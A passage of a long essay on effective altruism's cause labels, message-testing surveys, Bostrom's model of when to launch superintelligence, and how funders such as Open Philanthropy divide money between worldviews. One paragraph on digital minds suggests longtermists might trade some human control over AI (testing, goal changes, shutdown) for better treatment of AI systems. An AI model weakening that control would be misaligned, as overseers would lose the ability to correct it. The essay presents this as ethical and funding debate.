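Zabel had also been uneasy about honesty, but in the old approach. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism as an open-ended search for ways to do good while wanting them to end up working on AI and being fairly confident that they would. A commenter called JBentham replied that it could also be dishonest to work out how to get people to do what you want using arguments you don't find the most compelling yourself. JBentham thought recruiters could avoid this by being open about their own views and making it clear that they were appealing to people with different ones. Townsend does roughly this when he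 explains the new label, since he names both motives and says that some recommendations may suit only longtermists.

A commenter called Arepo considered the earlier talk of existential risk "substantially more dishonest" than the new language. Nanda and Alexander had proposed telling people that AI or a pandemic might kill them and everyone they know. Arepo considered this very misleading if the speaker ignores disasters that leave more than about 0.01% of people alive, which is about 800,000 people today. A listener who signed up to save her family would be surprised to learn that her new colleagues had little interest in a war that killed her family but left a million other people alive.

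He had made the same complaint about Zabel's memo in June. He thought she wanted to change only how people presented their work, not what they worked on. He argued that effective altruists who wanted to recruit people by appealing to their fear of death should either work more on nuclear war, climate change and less lethal pandemics, or say plainly which causes they had chosen and why.

His criticism is stronger for pandemics and nuclear war than for AI. The AI disaster that longtermists fear most, in which a superhuman system takes control, could well kill the listener too, so the warning is true and work to prevent the disaster would help her. A strict longtermist might not care much about a pandemic that killed her along with half the world. "Global catastrophic risk" covers such a pandemic, so an organisation that uses the newer label is being more honest about what the listener fears,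 provided that it also funds work on disasters of that size.

Barnes and Arepo both objected to recruiters giving one reason and acting on another. Stephen Clare suggested avoiding this by talking about "caring for future generations". This phrase keeps the distinction between a catastrophe that humanity recovers from and one that it does not, without asking people to adopt an "ism". Clare also thought it had warm associations and fitted well with environmentalism.

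### Recruits who could not change cause

Barnes's other worry was close to MacAskill's objection to promoting a means instead of the goal behind it. If work on catastrophic risks is the best use of resources only if longtermism is true, and longtermism turns out to be false, people should switch to whatever helps the current generation most. Barnes thought recruits who had never learned to compare causes impartially would not switch.

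Jelle Donders had made a point similar to Zabel's, and feared that a movement built on the risk alone could become dogmatic, understand its own arguments less well, and have less contact with people working on other problems.

Ollie Base, another commenter, imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and argued only that people should give to the best charities because they do an enormous amount of good. He suggested that the movement might then have taken much longer to notice AI. He said he was disagreeing in public partly because people have a financial incentive not to contradict the organisation that funds them. Nick Laing doubted that the simpler message would even recruit well. He thought that lasting movements rest on a developed philosophy, and that many people would agree with a warning about extinction but few would devote their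 lives to preventing it.

Zabel had anticipated part of Barnes's objection. She agreed that uncertainty about the best strategy was a reason for patience, but doubted that effective altruists would change their views so much that imminent transformative technology stopped being a plausible reason to focus on existential risk. She also wanted to keep the existing route strong so that some people would still compare causes.

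Barnes's example also works only if the case for catastrophic risk work fails without longtermism, which Vanessa denied. If the risk to people alive today is enough to justify the work, recruits have no reason to leave when longtermism fails. They could still respond to evidence that AI is less dangerous than they thought. But they might not notice if another problem became a better use of their time while AI remained dangerous.

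### What the message tests found

For most of this dispute, people were guessing about which words work, but MacAskill cited some data in his 2022 reply to Alexander. Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public. The three that did best were about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the uncomfortable odds that one's children or grandchildren would face some disaster, and a good future for "our children's children" and their children. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk".

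MacAskill concluded that longtermism was at least as appealing as existential risk. A reader replied that the first two messages were mostly about risk, and that even the third might have succeeded because of the idea of ensuring a good future. The third message does at least support Clare's suggestion. But none of the three contains the word "longtermism", so people who like the idea may still dislike the name.

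David Moss of Rethink Priorities (not Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project) told Barnes that neither this research nor the organisation's private studies had been designed to settle the question. He knew of no study that had been, and said that results often surprised the people who commissioned the research. So it was very uncertain whether the new vocabulary was even good public relations.

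Rethink Priorities was already looking for money to test longtermist framings and branding. In *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, it said that the debate had relied largely on speculation. Open Philanthropy later added $88,240. According to Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*, the grant came under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, the new name of Zabel's old programme. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have renamed the programme before paying for the test, which is weak evidence against the idea that it chose the name by calculating its public appeal.

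Rethink Priorities reported three pilot studies in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of names, a set of descriptions, or both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups and was the item people most often chose as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the better-liked names.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. About 78% of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism, but only about 51% would be expected to rate AI safety above global catastrophic risk reduction, practically a tie. Global catastrophic risk reduction was the topic people most wanted to learn more about, and longtermism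 came last.

These results favour Zabel's advice, with some qualifications. Even longtermism scored above the midpoint of 4, so people mildly liked it. The American study described longtermism as concern for a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of global catastrophic risk reduction gave concrete examples such as pandemics and nuclear war. A warmer description of longtermism might have narrowed the gap, but the description would not explain why the word also did badly on its own. Each participant in the British study also rated all the items, which encourages comparisons people would not make if they came across just one in ordinary life.

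The researchers warned readers not to change their views too much until larger studies had replicated the results. They had measured what the general public likes, whereas Zabel wanted to find the few people who would change careers. They also asked forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, to predict six of the comparisons. The forecasters correctly expected "existential risk reduction" to beat "longtermism", but they got four of the other five wrong. For example, they expected the British to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction.

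A later test gives less support for beginning with the danger of death. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

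This method shows only how the messages compare with one another, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. The survey also tested themes rather than labels such as "longtermism" or "global catastrophic risk". But its results challenge Zabel's assumption that a threat to your own life is the most natural place to start. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death and find an AI takeover hard to relate to their own experience. They think members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it. Zabel had similarly warned her readers not to assume that what had convinced them would convince everyone else.

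Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising people around jobs and children, partly because this could create demand for laws that also reduce AI's more severe risks. Barnes's objection applies more strongly here than it did to "global catastrophic risk". A campaigner mainly worried about extinction would be seeking support on a different problem, and the laws that solve it may not be the ones she wants. Rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, for example, could satisfy many of her supporters without making a superhuman system easier to control.

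## Where concern for the living and concern for the future recommend different work

Barnes also complained that the phrase "global catastrophic risks" leaves out work that longtermists have reason to fund. His examples included changing the long-run direction of civilisation, reforming institutions, researching which causes deserve priority, and "patient" philanthropy (saving money to give away much later). A donor who cares only about people alive today might see no reason to fund any of this. In a few cases the two kinds of donor would want opposite things, most importantly on how fast companies should develop AI.

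### Shelters and recovery plans

Suppose a $100 million shelter would keep 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else, and that such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening while the shelter is in use. On average the shelter saves 100 people, at $1 million each. By Alexander's figures, charities like those GiveWell recommends save a life for about $4,300, so a donor who counts only the living should not build it. A longtermist cares more about the chance that the survivors rebuild. If that chance is 10%, and 100 trillion people would follow them, the shelter adds 100 billion lives on average.

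Longtermists disagree about how much the world needs such a shelter. In the comments on Barnes's post, titotal found it easy to imagine a virus that kills half of humanity, but not one that reaches every bunker, remote village and Antarctic base. If so, remote places already provide most of the protection that a shelter would. Pablo replied that a virus which spared only the most remote people might still destroy humanity's potential, because a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other dangers for a long time. In that case, stored seeds, tools and instructions for rebuilding could matter as much as the shelter itself.

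Arepo thought effective altruists were far too confident that a civilisation would recover from collapse and go on to settle other planets. If Arepo is right, longtermists should worry more about disasters that kill far fewer than 99% of people, which already concern donors who count only the living.

Shelters probably help less against AI. As Pablo pointed out, an AI that causes a catastrophe may be trying to kill everyone, and a superhuman system could search for survivors.

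### Achieving 1% or 99% of humanity's potential

Barnes wrote that preventing extinction might only take humanity from 0% of its potential to 1%, leaving 99 times as much value still to gain. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve 1% of its potential. Removing all extinction risk would add 0.1% of that potential on average, while raising what survivors achieve from 1% to 2% would add 0.9%. A longtermist who believed these figures should prefer improving the future to preventing extinction if the two were about equally hard.

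In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to make the long-term future better if humanity survives. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most high-priority work does not need longtermism, but that this kind of work is the likely exception. Even a longtermist needs further reasons to fund it. People must be able to predict the effects of their actions and compare one action with another. The effects must also last, and the post assumes by default that they fade over time, except perhaps at turning points such as the arrival of transformative AI.

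The post also acknowledges that this work may look fairly ordinary. Strengthening institutions and stopping a small group from seizing power would help people alive today, who would otherwise live under that group's rule. The two donors disagree more clearly when the benefits come after everyone now alive has died. A longtermist might fund research on how to divide the resources of other star systems, while a donor who counts only the living would have no reason to.

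### Digital minds and suffering

Zabel's example of a possible conflict was the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows why such minds could come to dominate a longtermist's concerns. Bostrom assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the total would be 10<sup>23</sup>. If people used each star's energy to run computers instead, he estimated that the same stars could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human lives, a million billion times as many.

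Almost no digital minds exist yet, so a donor who counts only existing people gives them almost no weight. That would change if companies built AI systems with experiences. Developers keep AI under control by testing it, changing its goals and shutting it down, and some of this could harm a system that has interests. People who fear that AI will kill them have good reason to put control first. A longtermist who expects most future minds to be digital might accept somewhat less control in return for better treatment of these systems from the start.

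Some longtermists care mainly about preventing suffering. Barnes noted that reducing catastrophic risks might do harm by their standards, because a surviving humanity might continue factory farming indefinitely or cause suffering on a much larger scale. These longtermists would rather fund work on avoiding the worst futures than on preventing extinction. A donor who counts only people alive today wants to prevent extinction because it would kill those people.

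Taking animal welfare into account can reverse these positions. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* wrote that many effective altruists expect the near future to be bad on balance, because of the suffering of farmed and wild animals, but think the long-term future could be incredibly good. Someone who believes both needs some form of longtermism to oppose extinction.

### Saving money for the next century

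A donation of $1 million invested at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $11 million in 50 years and $131 million in 100. A longtermist can wait a century to spend it if better opportunities are likely to come along, but a donor who counts only people alive today cannot, because nearly all of them will be dead by then.

Concern for the living and concern for the future recommend more similar choices when AI timelines are short. A longtermist who expects transformative AI within ten years, and who thinks its arrival will largely determine what happens afterwards, should spend most of the money before then. Patient philanthropy makes more sense for longtermists who expect AI to take much longer, or who think that people in 2126 will still be able to change how the future goes.

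### What delay costs

In 2003, Bostrom began by estimating that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling our supercluster, even if all of them would be biological. This looks like an argument for hurrying, and someone who holds the total view might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology.

Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, because extinction would lose far more value than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could probably shorten or lengthen the delay by years or decades at most. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. He therefore calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

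If nobody alive today will live to see an advanced civilisation, each of them would lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered that a very important problem, roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, but not one that outweighs everything else. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will see such a civilisation below about 1%. Those who did might live for billions of subjective years with much greater abilities, so even a small chance could be worth a great deal to them. To benefit, they need civilisation to survive and the technology to arrive before they die of old age, so someone who counts only people alive today has to trade safety against speed.

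His 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached a similar conclusion. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of it, states that the person-affecting perspective favours developing advanced technology quickly because it may save people who would otherwise die this century.

### Bostrom's model for existing people

Bostrom gave no figures for that trade-off in 2003, but he later modeled it in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day.

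He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects it to cure ageing and give everyone the annual risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Suppose the only options are to launch it immediately or never. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

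**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by two percentage points. In the model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the possibility of dying before launch lowers their chance of survival by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best time to launch is after eight months.

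| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

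Bostrom regards these conclusions as fairly robust, but some of them change a lot with the assumptions. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the simplest model is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately, and if each additional year of life adds a little less value than the last, it is to wait about four years.

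His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. It may therefore be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. Progress then becomes much faster for a little over a year. If nobody can speed up AGI's arrival, the best plan is to pause for about four months once it exists, which brings the risk down to about 8%. If AGI were possible immediately, the best plan would be to build it and then pause for 1.3 years, leaving a risk of about 10.5%.

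Hurrying brings the launch forward by four years and makes extinction about two percentage points more likely. In this model, people alive today should accept the added risk in return for the earlier launch. By Bostrom's own 2003 calculation, a longtermist who holds the total view should be willing to wait more than 20 million years to avoid that two-point increase.

Even people alive today would disagree about the launch date. An 80-year-old has much less time to wait for a safer system than a healthy 20-year-old. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off will usually favour an earlier launch.

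Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation. He sets aside future generations and subjects he calls "arcane", including digital minds with moral status. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, push development into secret or military programmes, or never end. Longtermists should worry about some of these too, because a permanent pause could deprive humanity of most of its potential.

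### How much the answer depends on who counts

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year in today's population, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. If the rate were about 1%, which allows for some ageing, the best wait in the example of a 20% risk falling by a tenth a year would be almost nine years instead of eight months.

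Other critics objected to the values in the model. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit wrote that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but wants to know what it implies because it may be part of a more plausible view. He agreed that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but added that concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry.

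Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the same example, with Bostrom's death rate, they would wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

A longtermist can use the model too by maximising the expected length of civilisation instead of the expected length of existing lives. The table below compares the results when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The last two rows assume that civilisation could last a billion years and that a successful launch ends all other existential risks.

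| What the decision-maker counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, if 2.5% die each year | 8 months | 19% |
| Existing people, if 1% die each year | 9 years | 8% |
| Existing people who give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| All generations, with a 0.1% risk each year from other existential dangers | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All generations, with no other dangers | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |

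The 160-year figure is not realistic, because safety research is unlikely to keep improving at the same rate for that long. But the very large gap between the first row and the last two comes only from whose interests are counted. Assuming a more realistic death rate, or giving modest weight to later generations, removes much of that gap.

The model also leaves out some bad outcomes for people alive today. One commenter feared that powerful people might align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Someone who cares only about the living has as much reason to fear this as a longtermist does.

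The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who fears for their own life can therefore reasonably prefer to wait for AI if they expect it within a few years and think it is very dangerous.

Greenblatt also qualified his remark about speeding up AI. He was considering the view that the only experiences that matter are those fairly continuous with the ones people have today. Someone with that view wants people to survive until AI can transform their lives, and also wants the transformation to go well. Greenblatt did not know which of these deserves more effort, and suggested that very cheap cryonics (preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later) might deserve more than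 either.

Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer for AI. If people could expect to survive the delay, a donor who counts only the living could support a much slower and safer approach. Medical research on ageing would therefore narrow the two donors' disagreement about AI, although neither the longtermist portfolio nor its successor was designed with this effect in mind.

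### Grants that serve both purposes

Most current grants do not require a donor to choose a launch date. Technical safety research helps whether the launch is early or late, so donors concerned for the living and donors concerned for the future should both be glad to fund it. In Bostrom's simplest model, with an initial risk of 20%, increasing the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year lowers the risk at the best launch date from 19% to about 3%.

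However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) pointed out that people who care about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Someone who follows the 97% rule would refuse to launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone, but would launch it if a new technique reduced the chance to 95%, so the technique would make extinction more likely even though it made the system safer.

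The two donors disagree more often about policy grants. Chip export controls and taxes on data centres may slow AI even if governments adopt them for other reasons. A longtermist will usually welcome the extra time if researchers use it well and the slowdown does not create new dangers. A donor who counts only the living also has to subtract the benefits lost to people who die during the delay. Colbourn's estimate of a dollar per healthy life-year for campaigns to pause AI left out this loss.

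A grant can help people alive today without being the best way to help them. Commenting on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, Thornley wrote that, on one of the more optimistic calculations he had made with Shulman, reducing existential risk would save a living person for about $9,000. The same money would save about two people if spent on malaria prevention. Another commenter replied that if $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, reduced the risk by one percentage point, the cost would be $325 per life. Thornley conceded that any such estimate involves some guesswork, because there is little evidence of how much a given project reduces the risk.

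The post's main claim is therefore easier to defend if it is about whether AI safety deserves any money than if it is about how much. Max Nadeau, who works on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, thought that a funder does not need longtermism to support work on global catastrophic risks, but that longtermism clearly affects how Open Philanthropy ranks work on existential risks against work on lesser catastrophes. The post's author agreed.

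Suppose a Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio contains two grants of the same size. One reduces by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity, and the other reduces by 0.01 points the chance that AI kills everyone. Among people alive today, the pandemic grant saves about 8 million lives on average and the AI grant about 800,000, so a donor who counts only the living should choose the pandemic grant. If 100 trillion future lives depend on humanity's survival, the AI grant also saves about 10 billion of them on average, and a longtermist should choose it unless the pandemic would also do lasting damage to civilisation.

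These disagreements may become more common as people solve the easier problems. One commenter expected governments and other short-term funders to take up most of the cheap ways to reduce existential risk within a few decades. Longtermists would then be left with aims that few others share, such as making the future large and keeping settlers from spreading wild animal suffering to other planets. MacAskill had made a similar prediction when he called the agreement between the two groups fragile.

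## Whether worldview buckets still fit AI risk

Dividing its money between worldviews let Open Philanthropy buy bed nets without claiming that they did as much good as its AI grants, because the nets were for people alive now and the AI work was mainly for people who might live later. In his November 2023 post, Barnes pointed out that this reason for the division no longer holds if reducing catastrophic risks is also the most cost-effective way to help the current generation. The question would then be "just raw cost-effectiveness", he wrote, and he did not see why effective altruists would still give to global health or animal charities.

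Barnes doubted the premise himself, so he was challenging the people who believed it. A funder that believes it can either stop buying nets or find another reason to keep buying them.

### Reasons to keep buying bed nets

The simplest reply is that the estimate for AI is wrong. Estimates of what AI work costs per healthy life-year range from a few dollars to a few thousand, so a donor can reject the case that it helps people alive today without any moral disagreement. The estimate could also be right for the first grants but wrong for later ones. In the July 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. At the time, a donor concerned with people alive today had little reason to add more. The argument about later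 grants is weaker now, since Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical AI safety grants between 2024 and 2025.

A donor might instead accept the estimate and still want better evidence. Berger said funders put more than ten times as much money into campaigns against cages for hens because they could see the early campaigns working. He also said that if the US prison population had grown during five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to doubt those grants. It wouldn't shock him, he said, if the lack of such feedback were a far bigger disadvantage than people naively think. On this view, asking for evidence is part of estimating how much good a grant will do, and requires no moral theory. The need for evidence also counts against some AI work more than other AI work. Berger's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that researchers who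 try to fix faults in existing AI systems soon learn whether they have succeeded, and Berger agreed.

Giving more weight to animals answers only half of Barnes's question. It is a reason to fund hen campaigns over AI work, but also over bed nets. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* had made that case at length. Its sequel, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, reports that most of the critics still ranked animal welfare (AW) above global health (GH) as a use for additional money. One of them, Shulman, thought extra money does more in animal welfare because so few people fund it. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Chappell (2024) worried that global health was losing to both rivals, and that the "human-only neartermist" bucket protecting it had no adequate philosophical foundation.

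The bucket may never have had the foundation Barnes assumed. In January 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra said that the split between longtermists and near-termists was "not a purely philosophical one". Near-termist staff at Open Philanthropy cared about the future as altruistic people commonly do, and they counted benefits to it. They had funded Target Malaria, which hopes to eradicate the disease, partly because people not yet born would then never catch it. But they would not follow the argument about enormous future populations to the conclusion that only existential risk mattered.

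The longtermists' position depended on facts as well as values. Cotra said that even a long future on Earth might not make existential risk the top priority, because if humanity never becomes much safer than it is now, a later catastrophe could undo most of the benefit of preventing one today. In 2018 and early 2019, when Open Philanthropy was deciding which worldviews should receive most of its planned growth, she thought the most urgent factual question was when transformative AI would arrive. A forecast about technology was therefore meant to help set budgets named after moral views.

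Cotra's account is the best answer to Barnes. His puzzle depends on worldviews differing only in whose interests they count, but Karnofsky's definition included beliefs about method from the start. A donor can think that AI work is probably the best way to help people alive today and still keep some money for bed nets, because she does not fully trust the kind of estimate that favors AI work.

Accepting that answer weakens one of the original arguments for having buckets. When Karnofsky asked what people would agree to before knowing which of them would be rich, he imagined that they held different fundamental values, "not just different opinions" that perfect information would settle. Someone who cares only about the living and someone who cares about all future generations have different values in this sense. But if two people both care about the living and disagree only about whether AI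 grants can save them, one of them is mistaken, and a fair bargain between values gives a health charity no claim on the money. The practical arguments for buckets remain, such as Karnofsky's wish to have staff who knew several causes in case the organisation's best guess changed.

### A hundred dollars, divided four ways

Suppose a funder with $100 sets aside $40 for future generations, $40 for people alive today and $20 for animals, and that AI work is the most cost-effective way to help future generations. The funder could keep those moral buckets, divide the money by cause or by how speculative the work is, or set up separate funds and let donors choose.

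| How the money is divided | AI risk | Human health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By moral stance, if AI is the best buy only for future generations | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| By moral stance, if AI is also the best buy for people alive today | $80 | $0 | $20 |
| The same, with $25 of the present-people money kept for well-evidenced benefits | $55 | $25 | $20 |
| By cause, with $40 for catastrophic risks and $60 for health and wellbeing | $0–40 | $0–60 | $0–60 |
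| By attitude to speculation, with $55 for speculative work, all of it won by AI, and $45 for well-evidenced work | $55 | $0–45 | $0–45 |
| By donor, if ten people with the same mix of values give $10 each | $40–80 | $0–40 | $20 |

The $45 for well-evidenced work is the $25 from the third row plus the $20 for animals, assuming hen campaigns count as well evidenced. In the last row, four donors care most about future generations, four about people alive today and two about animals.

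### Two moral views paying for one cause

Keeping the moral buckets would require no new principle, since Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed two of them to fund the same cause.

The $80 in the table is an upper limit, because AI work can be the best use of the present-people bucket's first dollar but not its fortieth. Suppose these are the only funds for AI work, and that once the future-generations bucket has spent its $40, the next AI grant saves a healthy life-year for $40, compared with $50 for bed nets. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumes by default, the cost of a life-year rises in proportion to total spending, so AI work stops being more cost-effective than nets once it has received $50 in total. The present-people bucket's manager should then spend $10 on AI and $30 on nets. Health charities lose all of that bucket's money only if AI work is at least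 twice as cost-effective as nets when the future-generations money runs out.

If it is, the funder may still want to reserve something for them, as in the row where AI gets $55. Karnofsky foresaw this need in 2018. He thought that money from even a human-centred, near-termist bucket might go to highly unconventional work, so the bucket would not guarantee any money for plainly helping the poor. He therefore wanted about 10% of capital to go to "straightforward charity", which he would judge by reasonably simple estimates without exotic claims. If the other buckets gave less than that, he would make up the difference. With a reserve of $10 instead of $25, AI would get up to $70.

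Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying justification for the reserve. One of his reasons was that he would instinctively distrust a funder who gave nothing of the kind. Colleagues on the board were more worried that an organisation with only ambitious causes might deceive itself. Neither reason requires nets to do as much good as AI work, so both still apply under the present-people case. However, they support a fixed minimum and do not explain why a funder with more money would raise its health giving to ten times that minimum.

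The buckets can also fail in the opposite direction, when their managers reject a grant that the funder as a whole should want. Suppose a $10 grant does as much good for future generations as $7 spent on the best alternative for them, and as much good for people alive today as $5 spent on the best alternative for them. Each manager would turn it down, although together they would get $12 worth of good for $10. In a comment on Chappell's post, jackva described a similar problem in climate policy. Moving from coal to gas is a 15-fold improvement for air pollution but only a twofold one for carbon emissions, while removing sulphur from diesel greatly reduces air pollution but hardly helps the climate. Someone who cares about deaths from both might do best with a project that isn't the best option for either problem alone. The managers of two moral buckets could solve this by splitting the cost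 of a grant, if they can agree on how much each should pay.

The main advantage of moral buckets is that the accounts show why a cause is funded. If new evidence moved the likely date of an AI catastrophe from 2035 to 2100, some of the money set aside for present people would go back to bed nets, while the money for future generations would stay with AI risk. Nobody would need to renegotiate the budget or work out afterwards which grants had depended on short timelines. Barnes's complaint about people who give one reason and act on another would also be harder to make.

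People's moral views are more varied than the buckets. In a comment on Barnes's post, Arepo objected to treating concern for current generations and concern for an astronomically large future as the only reasonable options. He thought someone might accept the philosopher David Thorstad's arguments that the long-term future has much less expected value than longtermists claim, and still care a great deal about the next few generations. Berger told 80,000 Hours that he gave some weight to raising average wellbeing in the future, but was not keen to make the population larger or smaller. He added that this intuition does not match a clean philosophical position. A funder could create a bucket for each such view, but each bucket would soon get very little money.

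### Cause labels and the judgements behind them

Dividing work by cause avoids the question of why anyone supports it. Titotal, another commenter on Chappell's post, liked the label "global health and development" because it does not require a very specific worldview, so people can start from their own values and decide from the evidence whether the cause suits them. Giving What We Can had defended its catastrophic-risk label in much the same way. Under this division, staff also know what to work on, and a virologist can apply for a grant without taking a position on population ethics.

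In the example, however, someone has to decide that catastrophic risks get $40 and health and wellbeing gets $60. Suppose the funder then becomes convinced that AI is the best buy for people alive today. With moral buckets, the existing rules would move up to $40 more to AI. With cause budgets, AI would get nothing extra until somebody revisited the split. They would then have to compare children, hens and future generations, which is the comparison the buckets were meant to organise. AI might also get less than $40, since the same budget pays for work on pandemics.

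Dividing grants by cause can hide a moral division, as Open Philanthropy's Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio shows. The portfolio covers both bed nets and hen campaigns, and its name doesn't indicate how much a hen counts. Oehlsen, who led the portfolio's grantmaking before she became president, agreed with a critic that Open Philanthropy had not shared much about how it decided this. She also said it was unsure whether to aim for equal returns on the next dollar spent on people and on animals, or to continue with worldview diversification. If it became confident that returns should be equal, and still saw large differences between them, she expected the allocation to change. A large amount of money would then move between people and animals without any change to the portfolio's name.

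Jason, a commenter on Chappell's post, thought it very valuable for a funder as dominant as Open Philanthropy to communicate what it really believes. He said its health grants had plainly treated saving lives as good in itself, so it would not be honest to explain them by a philosophy invented later. If Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to spend a certain share on saving human lives, in his opinion, their advisers had no duty to construct a theory that produced that share. Chappell replied that he was asking Open Philanthropy to change what it really believes.

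I think Jason's standard is the right test for cause labels, and they can pass it. A funder can say that it gives $60 to health and wellbeing because its donors want that, or because it distrusts the estimates for AI. Readers then know what would change the share. The problem arises when a funder doesn't explain the share. Berger's promised "house view" on dividing assets between worldviews would have explained it.

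### Moral views inside a cause

People who want to keep moral buckets can also argue that, even if everyone agrees that AI deserves the money, the two views recommend different projects within a cause, such as a longer or shorter pause before deploying a powerful system. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours an example from biology. Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff wanted people to work on biological risks that could become global catastrophes, not on biological risks in general, and so few people fit that description that finding them took almost all the effort of selecting grants. A team that forgot why it wanted such people could easily drift towards funding work on ordinary outbreaks, where there are many more experts. The label "global catastrophic risk" would exclude seasonal flu, but not a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves civilisation intact.

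The defence shows that moral views should affect which grants a team makes, but not that each view needs its own budget. A team with a single budget could score every proposal twice, once for how many living people it is likely to save and once for how much it protects the long-term future. Many technical safety grants would do well on both scores, and for those the moral disagreement makes no difference. For the rest, the team would need a rule, such as weighting the scores equally or using each score to choose half of the grants. Either rule is a moral judgement, but the team would have written it down, and it would apply only where the two views disagree.

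This would be harder than it sounds for AI, because the scores would be very rough. It would still be better than leaving the choice to whichever programme officer reads the proposal.

### How far to follow an argument

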